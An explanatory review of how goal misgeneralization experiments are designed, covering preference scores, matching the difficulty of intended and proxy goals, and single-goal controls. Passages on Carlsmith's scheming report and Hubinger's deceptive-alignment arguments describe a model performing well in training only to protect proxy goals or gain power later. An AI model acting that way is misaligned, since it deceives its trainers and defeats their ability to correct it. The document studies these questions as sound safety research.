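# Matching the difficulty of intended and proxy goals in goal misgeneralization experiments

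## What a misgeneralization experiment measures and how unequal difficulty distorts it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained model keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the feedback is correct, because if the training situations fit two goals equally well, the feedback rewards both and the model may learn either. Researchers reproduce the problem in small experiments. They train a model in situations where two goals call for the same behaviour, test it in situations where the goals call for different behaviour, and count how often it acts on each. The count is meant to show which goal the model tends to learn, but it may only reflect that one goal was easier to see, learn or carry out, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

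### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the failure with an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it does not know. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept receiving penalties, even though its inputs included its past reward. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

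Both agents failed to generalize, but only the first is a case of *goal* misgeneralization, because it still navigated around obstacles and imitated its partner well while pursuing the wrong goal. The upside-down agent no longer acted competently, which researchers call a capability failure. Their rewards differ too. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1 in this world, while one that follows the anti-expert loses much more.

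Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, which matters for any experiment comparing two goals. Without this condition, an agent that cannot reach the intended goal would look the same as one that can but pursues something else. Their provisional criterion for capability is whether a little further tuning would get the model to do the task. In their sense, a goal is a task that the model's behaviour can be described as solving well, so the model need not represent the goal internally or desire it. "Prefers" and "pursues" are likewise best read as descriptions of behaviour.

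Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to define the difference between the two failures precisely. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes.) They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. In the first, the agent is optimizing some reward function, and they average over candidate reward functions. In the second, the agent is a "device" that follows an arbitrary rule from observations to actions. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. They checked this method on paths generated by rule in a toy grid world. It assigned a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 to a path that wandered at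 random until it hit a familiar route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in bigger environments, so in practice experimenters look at the behaviour and judge whether a plausible goal explains it.

Goal misgeneralization is a different problem from a flawed reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which the model draws a wrong general lesson from its training data, from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal.

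### Ambiguous training, disambiguating test, preference score

The design has three parts, and one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments has all of them in a simple form. The maze comes from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games that generates new levels automatically. The agent receives an image of the maze and moves through it. In training, it earns its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random spot.

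Training is *ambiguous* when all or almost all of its levels fail to distinguish the goal the designer wants (the *intended goal*) from another goal (the *proxy goal*). For example, if "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" pick out the same object in every level, reward cannot favour one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives exact definitions. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level distinguishes them if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount.

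The same ambiguity arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to label computer code from training labels that are all correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they label adversarial code differently. According to Shah and colleagues, which policy a training run produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as its initial parameter values.

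In the *disambiguating test*, the two goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. An agent that had learned to seek yellow should go to the gem, and one that had learned to seek lines should go to the line. Because the placement is random, a habit of heading for a particular corner favours neither object.

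The last part is a *preference score*, here the share of test episodes in which the agent chooses one object over the other. The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but intended behavior if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. The training data doesn't determine which goal is correct, so the labels "intended" and "proxy" depend on what the designer wanted, and the experiment measures only how the agent resolves the ambiguity.

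A score like this depends on several decisions that a single percentage doesn't show. Langosco and colleagues left out the episodes in which the agent had to cross the red line to get to the gem, because a forced crossing isn't evidence of preference. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a later, detailed study of the maze experiment, scores preference and capability separately. It measures preference as the share of runs in which the agent picks up one object first, and capability as the average episode length, which in its simplified maze is about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

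The second number is necessary because even a random agent usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out, and would then look like an agent with a mild preference or none. Accidental contact also limits how high the first number can go. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treat 80% as a full preference.

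Researchers still use much the same design. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then run 100 episodes for each possible pair of objects. They record how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps.

### What the agent could see

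The agent sees the maze at a lower resolution than a person does. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at 100 randomly selected levels after the shrinking and found that the line had vanished completely in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. Where the objects survived, they took up one to four coloured pixels.

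So in this test the agent did not have as much chance to go by shape as to go by colour. In roughly half of the levels it had no red line to go to, whatever it had learned about lines.

Some arithmetic gives a sense of how much this matters. Take an imaginary agent that cares equally about colour and shape. If it sees one object it goes to that one, and if it sees both or neither it ends up at each half the time. Its share of gems is then one half plus half the gap in visibility:

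0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

An agent with no preference would score about 65% for the gem, whether the two objects tend to vanish in the same levels or in different ones. The right baseline for the reported 89% is therefore about 65% rather than 50%. The 65% is a rough estimate because it rests on a sample of 100 levels and ignores accidental contact.

On these assumptions, visibility alone does not bring the score to 89%, so something else probably favoured the gem. But subtracting 65 from 89 does not give the strength of a colour preference, because where only the gem is visible, even an agent that pursues only lines may well end up at the gem. Only levels in which both objects are visible present a choice, and these are at most about half of the levels. Running more episodes would not have helped, because with 102 episodes the standard error on 89% is already about three percentage points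 if the episodes are independent, which is small next to the fifteen-point shift caused by visibility.

The other differences that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found probably push the opposite way. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the line in training, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it, neither of which would help a colour-seeking agent to choose the gem. The shrinking also hides line objects in training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for levels where it could see no goal.

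They call the original result "relatively weak" for these reasons. When they rebuilt the maze with equally visible objects, changing only the random seed of the training run could change the preference.

### Inductive bias, evidence and extractability

Three terms help to say what went wrong, and the maze supplies an example of each.

An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to pick one generalization over others that fit the training data equally well. The maze experiment was meant to reveal such a bias. Colour and shape fit the training data equally well, and the agent generalized by colour. Brown and Young's results make it hard to conclude that agents of this kind are generally biased towards colour. Their agents, like those of 2022, are convolutional networks (a standard architecture for images) trained with the same algorithm, but in their mazes shape drove generalization more strongly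 than colour. They trained each agent with a single random seed and tried one architecture, so their ranking is also uncertain. Still, similar learners favoured opposite features in different mazes, which is a good reason to suspect that much of each result came from the maze.

*Evidence* is how much of the training data separates the two goals. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), which studies language tasks, defines it using two input properties, a *target feature* that marks the intended goal and a *spurious feature* that marks the proxy. Evidence is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target feature. If the maze designer wanted the agent to seek lines, the line shape is the target feature and yellow is the spurious one. Evidence would be the share of training levels that contain something yellow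 that is not a line and gives no reward. There were no such levels, so the evidence was zero.

In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalization.

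The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. In three grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two and about 1% in the third. They also explain why a small share can fail. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and fails only on a share α of levels loses at most α on average. Training never finds the perfect policy, so if it stops within α of the best average reward, it can end with a policy that pursues the proxy.

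*Extractability* is how easily a given model can detect a feature in its input. Lovering and colleagues compare detecting that a sentence contains the word "dog" with detecting that "dog" is the subject of the verb "run". A model may detect both, but the first is easier. In the maze, yellow is present in the pixel values themselves, while a shape has to be worked out from how several pixels are arranged. An object of one to four pixels shows very little of its shape, and when the line disappears altogether, its shape cannot be extracted.

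Lovering and colleagues propose that the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one, the less evidence a model needs before it relies on the target feature. Their experiments on synthetic sequences and on language models of the time support this. When training provides no such evidence, as in the maze, extractability can strongly affect which feature the model relies on.

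Extractability is arguably part of inductive bias, and so part of what the experiment should measure. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier than the intended goal, because the features are simpler or suit the model better, or because the proxy is rewarded more often. Someone who wants to forecast what a particular agent will do in a particular maze should leave those differences in. But the line vanishes because the image is shrunk, not because of the learner, and a difference in how easily a network picks up colour and shape is a narrower finding than a preference for one kind of goal. An 89% score combines all of these effects. To separate them, an experimenter has to make the two goals equally hard for the model in question and run the test again. The preference that remains is the *residual preference*, and its size is an open question.

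## Deciding which differences between the goals to remove

The shrunken images in the maze experiment belong in a forecast of what that agent will do, but they distort a test of whether such networks go by colour rather than shape. An experimenter therefore has to choose the claim before removing any difference between the goals, because a difference that distorts the evidence for one claim may be what another claim is about.

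### Five ways a goal can be harder

The vanishing line is hard to see because too little of it reaches the model. Experimenters can also directly set how much of a feature reaches the model. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) amplified one input feature relative to another, and its networks relied more on the stronger one when both predicted the label equally often.

A feature can be fully present in the input and still be hard to extract from a pretrained model's representations. One measure of this difficulty is codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's internal activations; fewer bits mean an easier feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports codelengths in GPT-2 for ten pairs of a target and a spurious feature. In one pair, the spurious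 feature needed 171 bits and the target feature 907; in another, the spurious feature needed 897 and the target feature 159. A model that always used the feature with the shorter codelength would misgeneralize on the first pair and behave well on the second.

If the model doesn't already represent the feature, it has to learn to. This is the only difficulty in the task used in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026). The network receives a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to discover which positions count. There are 252 possible halves with 10 bits and 184,756 with 20, so the feature is harder to learn when the strings are longer.

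Two goals can also be equally easy to recognise but take different amounts of work to carry out. An agent may recognise a gem in the open and a gem behind a locked door equally well, but it needs a key to reach the second. The extra work can be computation. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers a model that performs well in training only as a way to gain power later. Unlike a model that simply wants to do well in training, this model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well. He supposes this reasoning takes ten steps out of a possible 10,000, or about 0.1% of the model's computation.

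The last source of difficulty is a lack of evidence in the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, 2026) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5, in images where the digit's colour usually predicts the right answer. Each digit whose colour predicts the wrong answer is evidence for using shape instead of colour. If there are few such digits, the data provides little evidence for using shape, however easy the shape is to see.

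Changing one of the five can change another. The experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability (how easily the network picks it up) rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label. Marty and colleagues also give a formula for how difficulty and evidence trade off. They treat the learner as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost:

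total cost = L + N × D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed because of the rule's poor predictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the colour rule has L = 200 and D = 0.1, and the shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0. The colour rule needs fewer total bits, L + ND, until N reaches 800 / 0.1 = 8,000 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer after that. On the digit images, the networks changed features in the order this account predicts.

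So an experimenter who leaves a few wrong-coloured digits in the training set can get opposite results from a small and a large sample of the same data. If both rules fit the training data perfectly, D is zero for both and N has no effect, so on this account the simpler rule wins at every sample size.

### What each claim needs held equal

Experimenters usually want one of four kinds of claim, and each needs a different treatment.

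| Claim | Hold equal | Leave or vary |
|---|---|---|
| This agent will pursue the proxy in this setting | Nothing | Leave all five as they come |
| This kind of network goes by colour rather than shape | Seeing, carrying out, evidence | Leave finding and learning as they come |
| The kind of goal matters beyond its difficulty | All five | Nothing |
| Learners adopt a goal less often as it gets harder | Four of the five | Vary the remaining one on purpose |

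Even with a plain forecast, an experimenter who wants to call the outcome goal misgeneralization must check that the agent is still competent in the test setting. If it isn't, a low score is only a capability failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their trained policies on the proxy reward, which they had never used in training, and concluded that the policies could still pursue the proxy. In one environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the proxy was hard to define, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. No distinguishing level had more than three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

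When the claim is about a kind of network, the experiment should keep any difference in how easily the network finds and learns the two goals, because that difference depends on the network. A difference caused by shrinking the image does not depend on the network, so it can be removed.

A dispute in linguistics shows the problem with controls that do not fit the claim. For *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), researchers trained GPT-2 models on possible human languages and on invented ones that break the patterns of human language. The models learned the possible languages more efficiently, and some linguists took results like this as a sign that such models share human learning biases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a critical commentary, replies that the impossible languages that were hard to learn are simply more complex or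 more random, and that models learned several others easily. This criticism does not challenge the finding that GPT-2 learned one set of languages more efficiently, but it does count against the claim that the models favour human-like structure as such, because testing that claim requires languages of equal complexity.

### The objection that matching removes the bias

Holding all five equal invites an obvious objection:

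1. An inductive bias is anything, apart from fit to the training data, that leads a learner to one generalization rather than another.
2. Ease is one of those things. When two goals fit the data equally well, learners tend to adopt the easier one.
3. Ease depends on the learner as well as on the goal, so it is part of the learner's bias and not a flaw in the test.
4. Matching makes the two goals equally easy for the learner.

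It follows that matching removes at least part of the bias that the experiment was supposed to measure.

The definition in the first premise is a standard one: Gordon and desJardins, surveying machine-learning research on bias, start from Mitchell's 1980 version of it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also treats ease as part of the bias. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he describes a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. Which property it goes by when the colours are swapped is, he says, a question of which is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. (He adds that it is always colour. Brown and Young's agents, which went more by shape, suggest that "always" is too strong.)

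There is also good evidence that ease depends on the learner. Paren found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, coped better with noisy features but struggled with complex ones, while plain feedforward networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not be the only cause. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, altered only the nonlinear functions inside small transformers, a change specified by 128 numbers. Versions tuned for mathematics did worse than standard transformers on ordinary language and code.

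Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, use description length itself as the measure of bias. In one experiment they trained networks on four examples that fit two rules, "output the middle symbol" and "output the fifth symbol". They then measured how much information it took to transmit each rule's answers on new inputs, retraining the network as the answers came in. For a transformer, the middle-symbol rule took 4.84 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the fifth-symbol rule took 35.04. For a convolutional network, the two rules took 202.64 and 0.00 nats. If "difficulty" means description length, a test that matches the difficulty of two rules cannot find a bias between them, because by definition the learner has no bias between rules with equal description lengths.

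That result comes from the definition, though. Kharitonov and Chaabouni start measuring after the network has trained on the ambiguous examples, so their score already reflects the network's preference. An experimenter who wants to match two goals measures the difficulty of each before training on ambiguous examples, for example by how long the model takes to learn it alone. The model may still favour one of two goals that are equal on that measure.

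Carlsmith argues in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that if "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", it is trivially true that learners favour simple solutions. The claim has content only if simplicity can be measured independently. Paren lists some of the available measures: the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how well a linear probe can read the feature before training. Paren expects most of them to agree outside specially built cases. But none is the agreed standard, so any preference that remains after the experimenter equates the goals' simplicity is relative to the measure used.

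The objection is partly right, because a residual preference is only the part of the learner's inductive bias that the chosen measure of difficulty does not explain. Reporting it as the whole bias would be a mistake.

Linguists who study sound patterns already make this distinction. *Substantive bias and variation in the acquisition of vowel harmony* (2023) separates two learning biases, a structural bias against complex patterns and a substantive bias towards phonetically natural ones. In *Structure and substance in artificial-phonology learning. Part II*, Moreton and Pater (2012) reviewed experiments on how people learn invented sound patterns and found the effects of complexity robust and the effects of phonetic content "elusive and unreliable". Because the learners were people, this is only a hint for neural networks, but it is a reason to prepare for small residual preferences.

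### When difficulty is the cause under study

Some hypotheses are about difficulty itself, so they can't be tested with goals matched for difficulty. Hubinger's argument in *Sticky goals* is an example. He imagines a model that picked up some proxy goals early in training and has since learned what the training process rewards. Training can improve the model's score in two ways. It can replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of the training objective, so that the model pursues the objective for its own sake. Or it can turn the proxies into long-term goals, so that the model pursues the training objective to protect them. Hubinger calls the second outcome deceptive alignment.

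He argues that the pointer gets harder to create as the training objective becomes more complex, while the difficulty of making the proxies long-term stays about the same. So training on complex enough objectives should produce deception, however readily it replaces existing goals. An experimenter who equated the two difficulties couldn't test this argument, because it depends on the difference between them. The right experiment is to train models on increasingly complex objectives, keep everything else fixed, and look for the point where the outcome changes.

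Hubinger's proposed experiment has only one level of complexity. An agent first learns to build diamond houses in one area of the game Minecraft. It then trains on collecting diamonds while locked out of that area. Finally, the experimenters let it back in and see whether it builds houses again. This would measure how firmly a goal persists, but testing the claim about complexity would require repeating the experiment with simpler and more elaborate buildings. One commenter also asked for separate evidence that anything carries over through this kind of retraining. Without it, experimenters could not distinguish a goal that does not persist from a setup in which nothing persists.

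His premise is also disputed. Carlsmith argues that once a model has a concept, pointing to it may take very few parameters. If a model had 2^50 concepts, an efficient code would need at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. But Carlsmith is counting the parameters a pointer takes up in the finished model, while Hubinger is mostly concerned with how training produces the pointer. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he compares the model to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. A rough pointer is easy to learn, but each correction has to be learned from cases where the rough version fails. A pointer could therefore take little space to store and still be slow to learn accurately. This is another reason to test the effect of varying the objective's complexity.

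### Matched and unmatched questions

Statisticians have the same problem when one variable affects another partly through a third. Here, the kind of goal may affect which goal the model adopts both directly and through the goal's difficulty. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) separates the total change in the outcome when the cause changes from the change that remains when the intermediate variable is held fixed. An unmatched test measures something like the first, and a matched test something like the second.

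The 2023 primer *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* gives an example with a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, for a total effect of 0.48. Holding the intermediate variable fixed lowers the estimate to 0.35, which is correct only if the researcher wants the direct effect.

In that example both effects push the same way. They can also push in opposite directions. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to fetch the crates named on a printed list, and in training every listed crate is also red. In the test it has to choose between a listed blue crate and an unlisted red one. These figures are invented:

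| Test | Robot fetches the red crate | Robot fetches the listed crate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched: bright red paint, small print | 80% | 20% |
| Matched: duller paint, larger print, all five sources equal | 35% | 65% |

If a robot with no preference would choose each crate half the time, this robot leans 15 points towards the list at equal difficulty. The difference in difficulty then moves it 45 points towards red, so it chooses red 50 − 15 + 45 = 80% of the time.

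A warehouse that keeps its bright paint and small print should plan for the robot to be wrong 80% of the time. Its managers would trust the robot if they saw only the matched result. With only the unmatched result, they might conclude that the robot has a bias toward colour and not bother with larger print, which is part of the change that reversed the result.

The 35% is also limited because it comes from one level of difficulty, and the robot's choices might split differently between two easy goals than between two hard ones.

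## Checking that each goal can be learned alone

The invented warehouse robot had to choose between red crates and crates on a printed list. If it could not have learned to read the list, its trips to the red crates would show nothing about its preferences, because it could have learned only one of the goals. An experimenter can rule this out with a *single-goal control*, in which they train the same model in the same way on data that fits only one of the goals, test it on new kinds of input, and then do the same for the other goal.

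A high score on the ambiguous task does not show that each goal can be learned alone. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) trained language models to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog that is barking can swim", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front: "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" In the training sentences the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules worked, and the models generally reached 100% on new sentences of the same kind within 500 training steps. These scores show that the models had found a rule that works, but not that they could have learned the other one. The proxy-reward check by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also does not show how hard the proxy is to learn by itself.

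### Building the control data

One option for the control is to hold the rival feature constant. In the control sets for *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), when the label depended on whether a sentence was set indoors or outdoors, every sentence was about a human. The model then never has to ignore a rival feature that varies.

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) trained small networks to classify images by a symbol, by a background pattern, or by both. A network trained on symbols alone did best on images with symbols alone, and scored only 67.93% when the test images also contained the pattern. A control on stripped-down inputs can therefore overstate how well a model will handle the inputs in the main experiment.

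It is safer to let the rival vary independently of the label. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a suitable grid of images, which combines every colour with every shape and has as many colours as shapes. Labelling the grid by row gives a colour task, and labelling it by column gives a shape task. Ambiguous training uses only the diagonal, where each shape comes in one colour. Training both controls on the full grid gives them identical images, so any difference in the results comes from the labels.

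The test inputs also have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because a network can memorize its way through a narrow set. A classifier that trains and is tested on sentences from the same source can score perfectly even when the labels are random. (The random-label control task turns this into a measure of how much a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can learn by itself. It shares a name with the single-goal control but does another job.)

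### Twenty ambiguous tasks and nine controls

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built their experiment around controls of this kind. They studied RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from text. They wanted to know whether more of this general training, called pretraining, makes the model more likely to use grammatical features when it later learns a specific task. They chose four linguistic features and five surface features:

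| Kind | What the classifier has to detect |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | An irregular past-tense verb ("slept") |
| Linguistic | An adjective |
| Linguistic | The control construction ("Sue is eager to sleep", as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep") |
| Linguistic | A main verb ending in "-ing" |
| Surface | "The" as the first word |
| Surface | More than a set number of words |
| Surface | The word "the" anywhere |
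| Surface | "The" before "a" |
| Surface | Title case |

"Control construction" is a grammatical term unrelated to experimental controls. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gave 20 ambiguous tasks of 50,000 sentences each. The nine control tasks, one for each feature, had 30,000 sentences each.

In one ambiguous task, every training sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" also contains "the", and no other training sentence does. The test sentences reverse the pairing. They also come from different templates. In training, the classifier must distinguish the main verb from a verb inside a relative clause ("this person who sang tunes"). In the test, the distracting verb is in a noun complement clause ("these reports that all students built that school"). For tasks that depend on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, Warstadt and colleagues also split the words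 between training and test, so the model could not pass by memorizing a list. They held out ambiguous sentences from the new templates to check that a model could handle the new sentence types whichever rule it had learned.

Their preference score, the *linguistic bias score*, is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always goes by the linguistic feature, −1 if it always goes by the surface feature, and 0 if it shows neither bias. When the two classes are the same size and the model makes errors equally often on both, it works out as

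score = 2 × (share of answers that match the linguistic label) − 1

The controls use the same correlation, with a pass mark of 0.7, or about 85% correct under these conditions. If a combination of model and learning rate scored below 0.7 on a feature's control, Warstadt and colleagues excluded all of that combination's results on tasks involving the feature.

They pretrained 12 models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion. Three learning rates, nine controls and four versions of each ambiguous task brought the total to 3,471 training runs. Most models scored near the ceiling on most controls, except that those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and control-construction tasks.

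Warstadt and colleagues dropped a tenth feature, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms (as in "The little girl likes the big dog"), because only RoBERTa-base could solve the control. If they had kept it and skipped the controls, the smaller models would probably have relied on the surface feature. This would have looked like a strong surface bias, when in fact the models could not do the antonym task.

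A standard test in image recognition has a similar weakness. It shows a network images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counts how often the network names each object. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, identified the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21% when they could answer with any label. Most of the time they recognized neither, so the ratio of the two is weak evidence of preference. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. On a new set of images they built with clearer cues, the figures rose to 46% for shape and 63% for texture, so the two cues were still not equally easy to recognize.

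### Learning a feature and preferring it

Most of Warstadt and colleagues' models relied on the surface feature even on tasks where they had passed both controls. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the linguistic features, though it still relied on the surface feature much of the time. The models learned to represent linguistic features from little pretraining data but came to prefer them only after pretraining on about 30 billion words.

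The 30-billion-word threshold is approximate, because Warstadt and colleagues tested nothing between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and RoBERTa-base had also read news and web text that the other models had not. The kind of text also matters. Mueller and Linzen found that their models came to favour the correct question rule with about a tenth as much pretraining data when the text was simple language, such as speech to children. Because of the exclusion rule, the small models' overall scores come from fewer tasks than RoBERTa-base's, so comparing models within one pair of features is safest. The linguistic bias grew with pretraining in those comparisons too.

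*Mini Minds* (2023), an entry in a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text, reused 11 of the tasks and found the same gap between ability and preference. Its models scored above 0.9 on every control task except the one for the control construction in syntax, and they did worse on the ambiguous tasks.

Recent studies have moved the design from fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) to pretraining text. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) took Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese and removed the sentences that support a rule based on sentence structure over one based on word order. It then made a second version of each corpus, of the same length, with such sentences put back in. If a model trained on the second corpus still fails to learn the structural rule, its failure on the first, ambiguous corpus is not evidence of a preference for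 the word-order rule. The second corpus is only a rough control, because the evidence is scattered through ordinary text, from which the model also learns many other things.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Transformers trained on about as much text as a child hears only partly learned the intended grammatical rules, and adding direct evidence for the rules did not help much. So the models' poor performance without that evidence cannot simply be attributed to a bias towards some other rule, because they may not have been able to learn the intended rules from that much text at all.

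### How much evidence switches a model

Two models that rely on the surface feature on every ambiguous task get the same score, although one may be much closer to switching to the linguistic rule. To tell them apart, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit the linguistic rule and contradict the surface rule. They call this *inoculation*.

| Pretraining | Share of disambiguating data at which the linguistic rule began to win |
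|---|---|
| 1 million words | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partway through the switch with none |

The number of contrary examples needed is small in absolute terms. On the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 out of 10,000 to adopt the linguistic rule reliably, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words each needed 100.

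The share of counterexamples needed to move a model off the surface rule shows how strongly the model favors that rule, but not why. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) suggests that a few counterexamples are enough as long as the intended feature is not too much harder to extract than the shortcut. A model that needs 1% may therefore have a strong bias towards title case, or it may just have trouble recognizing irregular verbs.

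The switch can also be less gradual than an average suggests. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports 80 training runs on the question-formation task for each of several shares of disambiguating data, with only the random seed differing between runs at the same share. The average test score began to rise at 10% disambiguating data, but the scores of individual runs clustered near 0% or near 100%. More disambiguating data seems to change the odds that a run learns the right rule, and a study with one run per setting could easily miss this. The runs fell into two clusters even with 100% disambiguating data. That setting is close to a single-goal control for the correct rule, and some runs failed it, so a control also needs several seeds.

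### What a ceiling score hides

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly teaches a model which features matter, rather than how to extract them, because the controls reach the ceiling early while the preference keeps changing. But a control at the ceiling cannot show further improvement. Suppose that a model needs 5,000 examples to learn to spot irregular verbs and 50 to learn to spot title case. With a large enough training set, both controls would score near 1. More pretraining might reduce the 5,000 examples to 500 without changing the control score. The model would then be more likely to go by the verbs, as Warstadt and colleagues observed, but because the verbs had become easier to spot. Lovering and colleagues' account of extractability and evidence predicts the same thing.

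The differences between surface features fit this alternative reading. Most of the models made little use of sentence length but relied heavily on title case. Length in words is not obvious from RoBERTa's input, which is split into pieces that are often shorter than a word. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran the same tasks on other models, also describes length as the hardest surface feature to detect. This doesn't prove that difficulty caused the preferences, which would require measuring difficulty separately from the preference scores.

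Small networks can rely on an easy feature over a harder, more predictive one. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a network could read one feature directly off its input but had to combine inputs to compute the other. It relied on the easy feature even when that feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the hard one 0.9.

### Recording how fast each goal is learned

The control runs can supply the missing measurement if the experimenter records how quickly the model learns each goal. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for shape and texture. They trained two standard image networks on the same images, once with shape labels and once with texture labels, using from 5% to 100% of the training data. They compared accuracy at each data size and over the course of training. One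 of their image sets consists of large letters drawn with many small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" are both letters and are in principle equally recoverable. On these images, both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet learned shape from less data and in less time than texture.

When the same kinds of network learn from ordinary photographs, they classify mostly by texture. Hermann and colleagues infer that this bias comes from the photographs rather than the networks. Texture may instead be easier to learn than shape from photographs but not from letters. So an experimenter should measure how long each goal takes to learn on the inputs that the ambiguous experiment will use.

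One of two common ways to measure how quickly a model learns a goal is to count training steps. This takes a single run, in which the experimenter tests the model on held-out data and records the first step at which it reaches a chosen score and stays there. The tests have to be frequent. Mueller and Linzen saved their models every 500 steps, and most had already solved the task by the first save, so those saves could not be used to rank two goals by speed. Step counts also depend on the learning rate and the number of examples per step, so both should be the same as in the ambiguous run.

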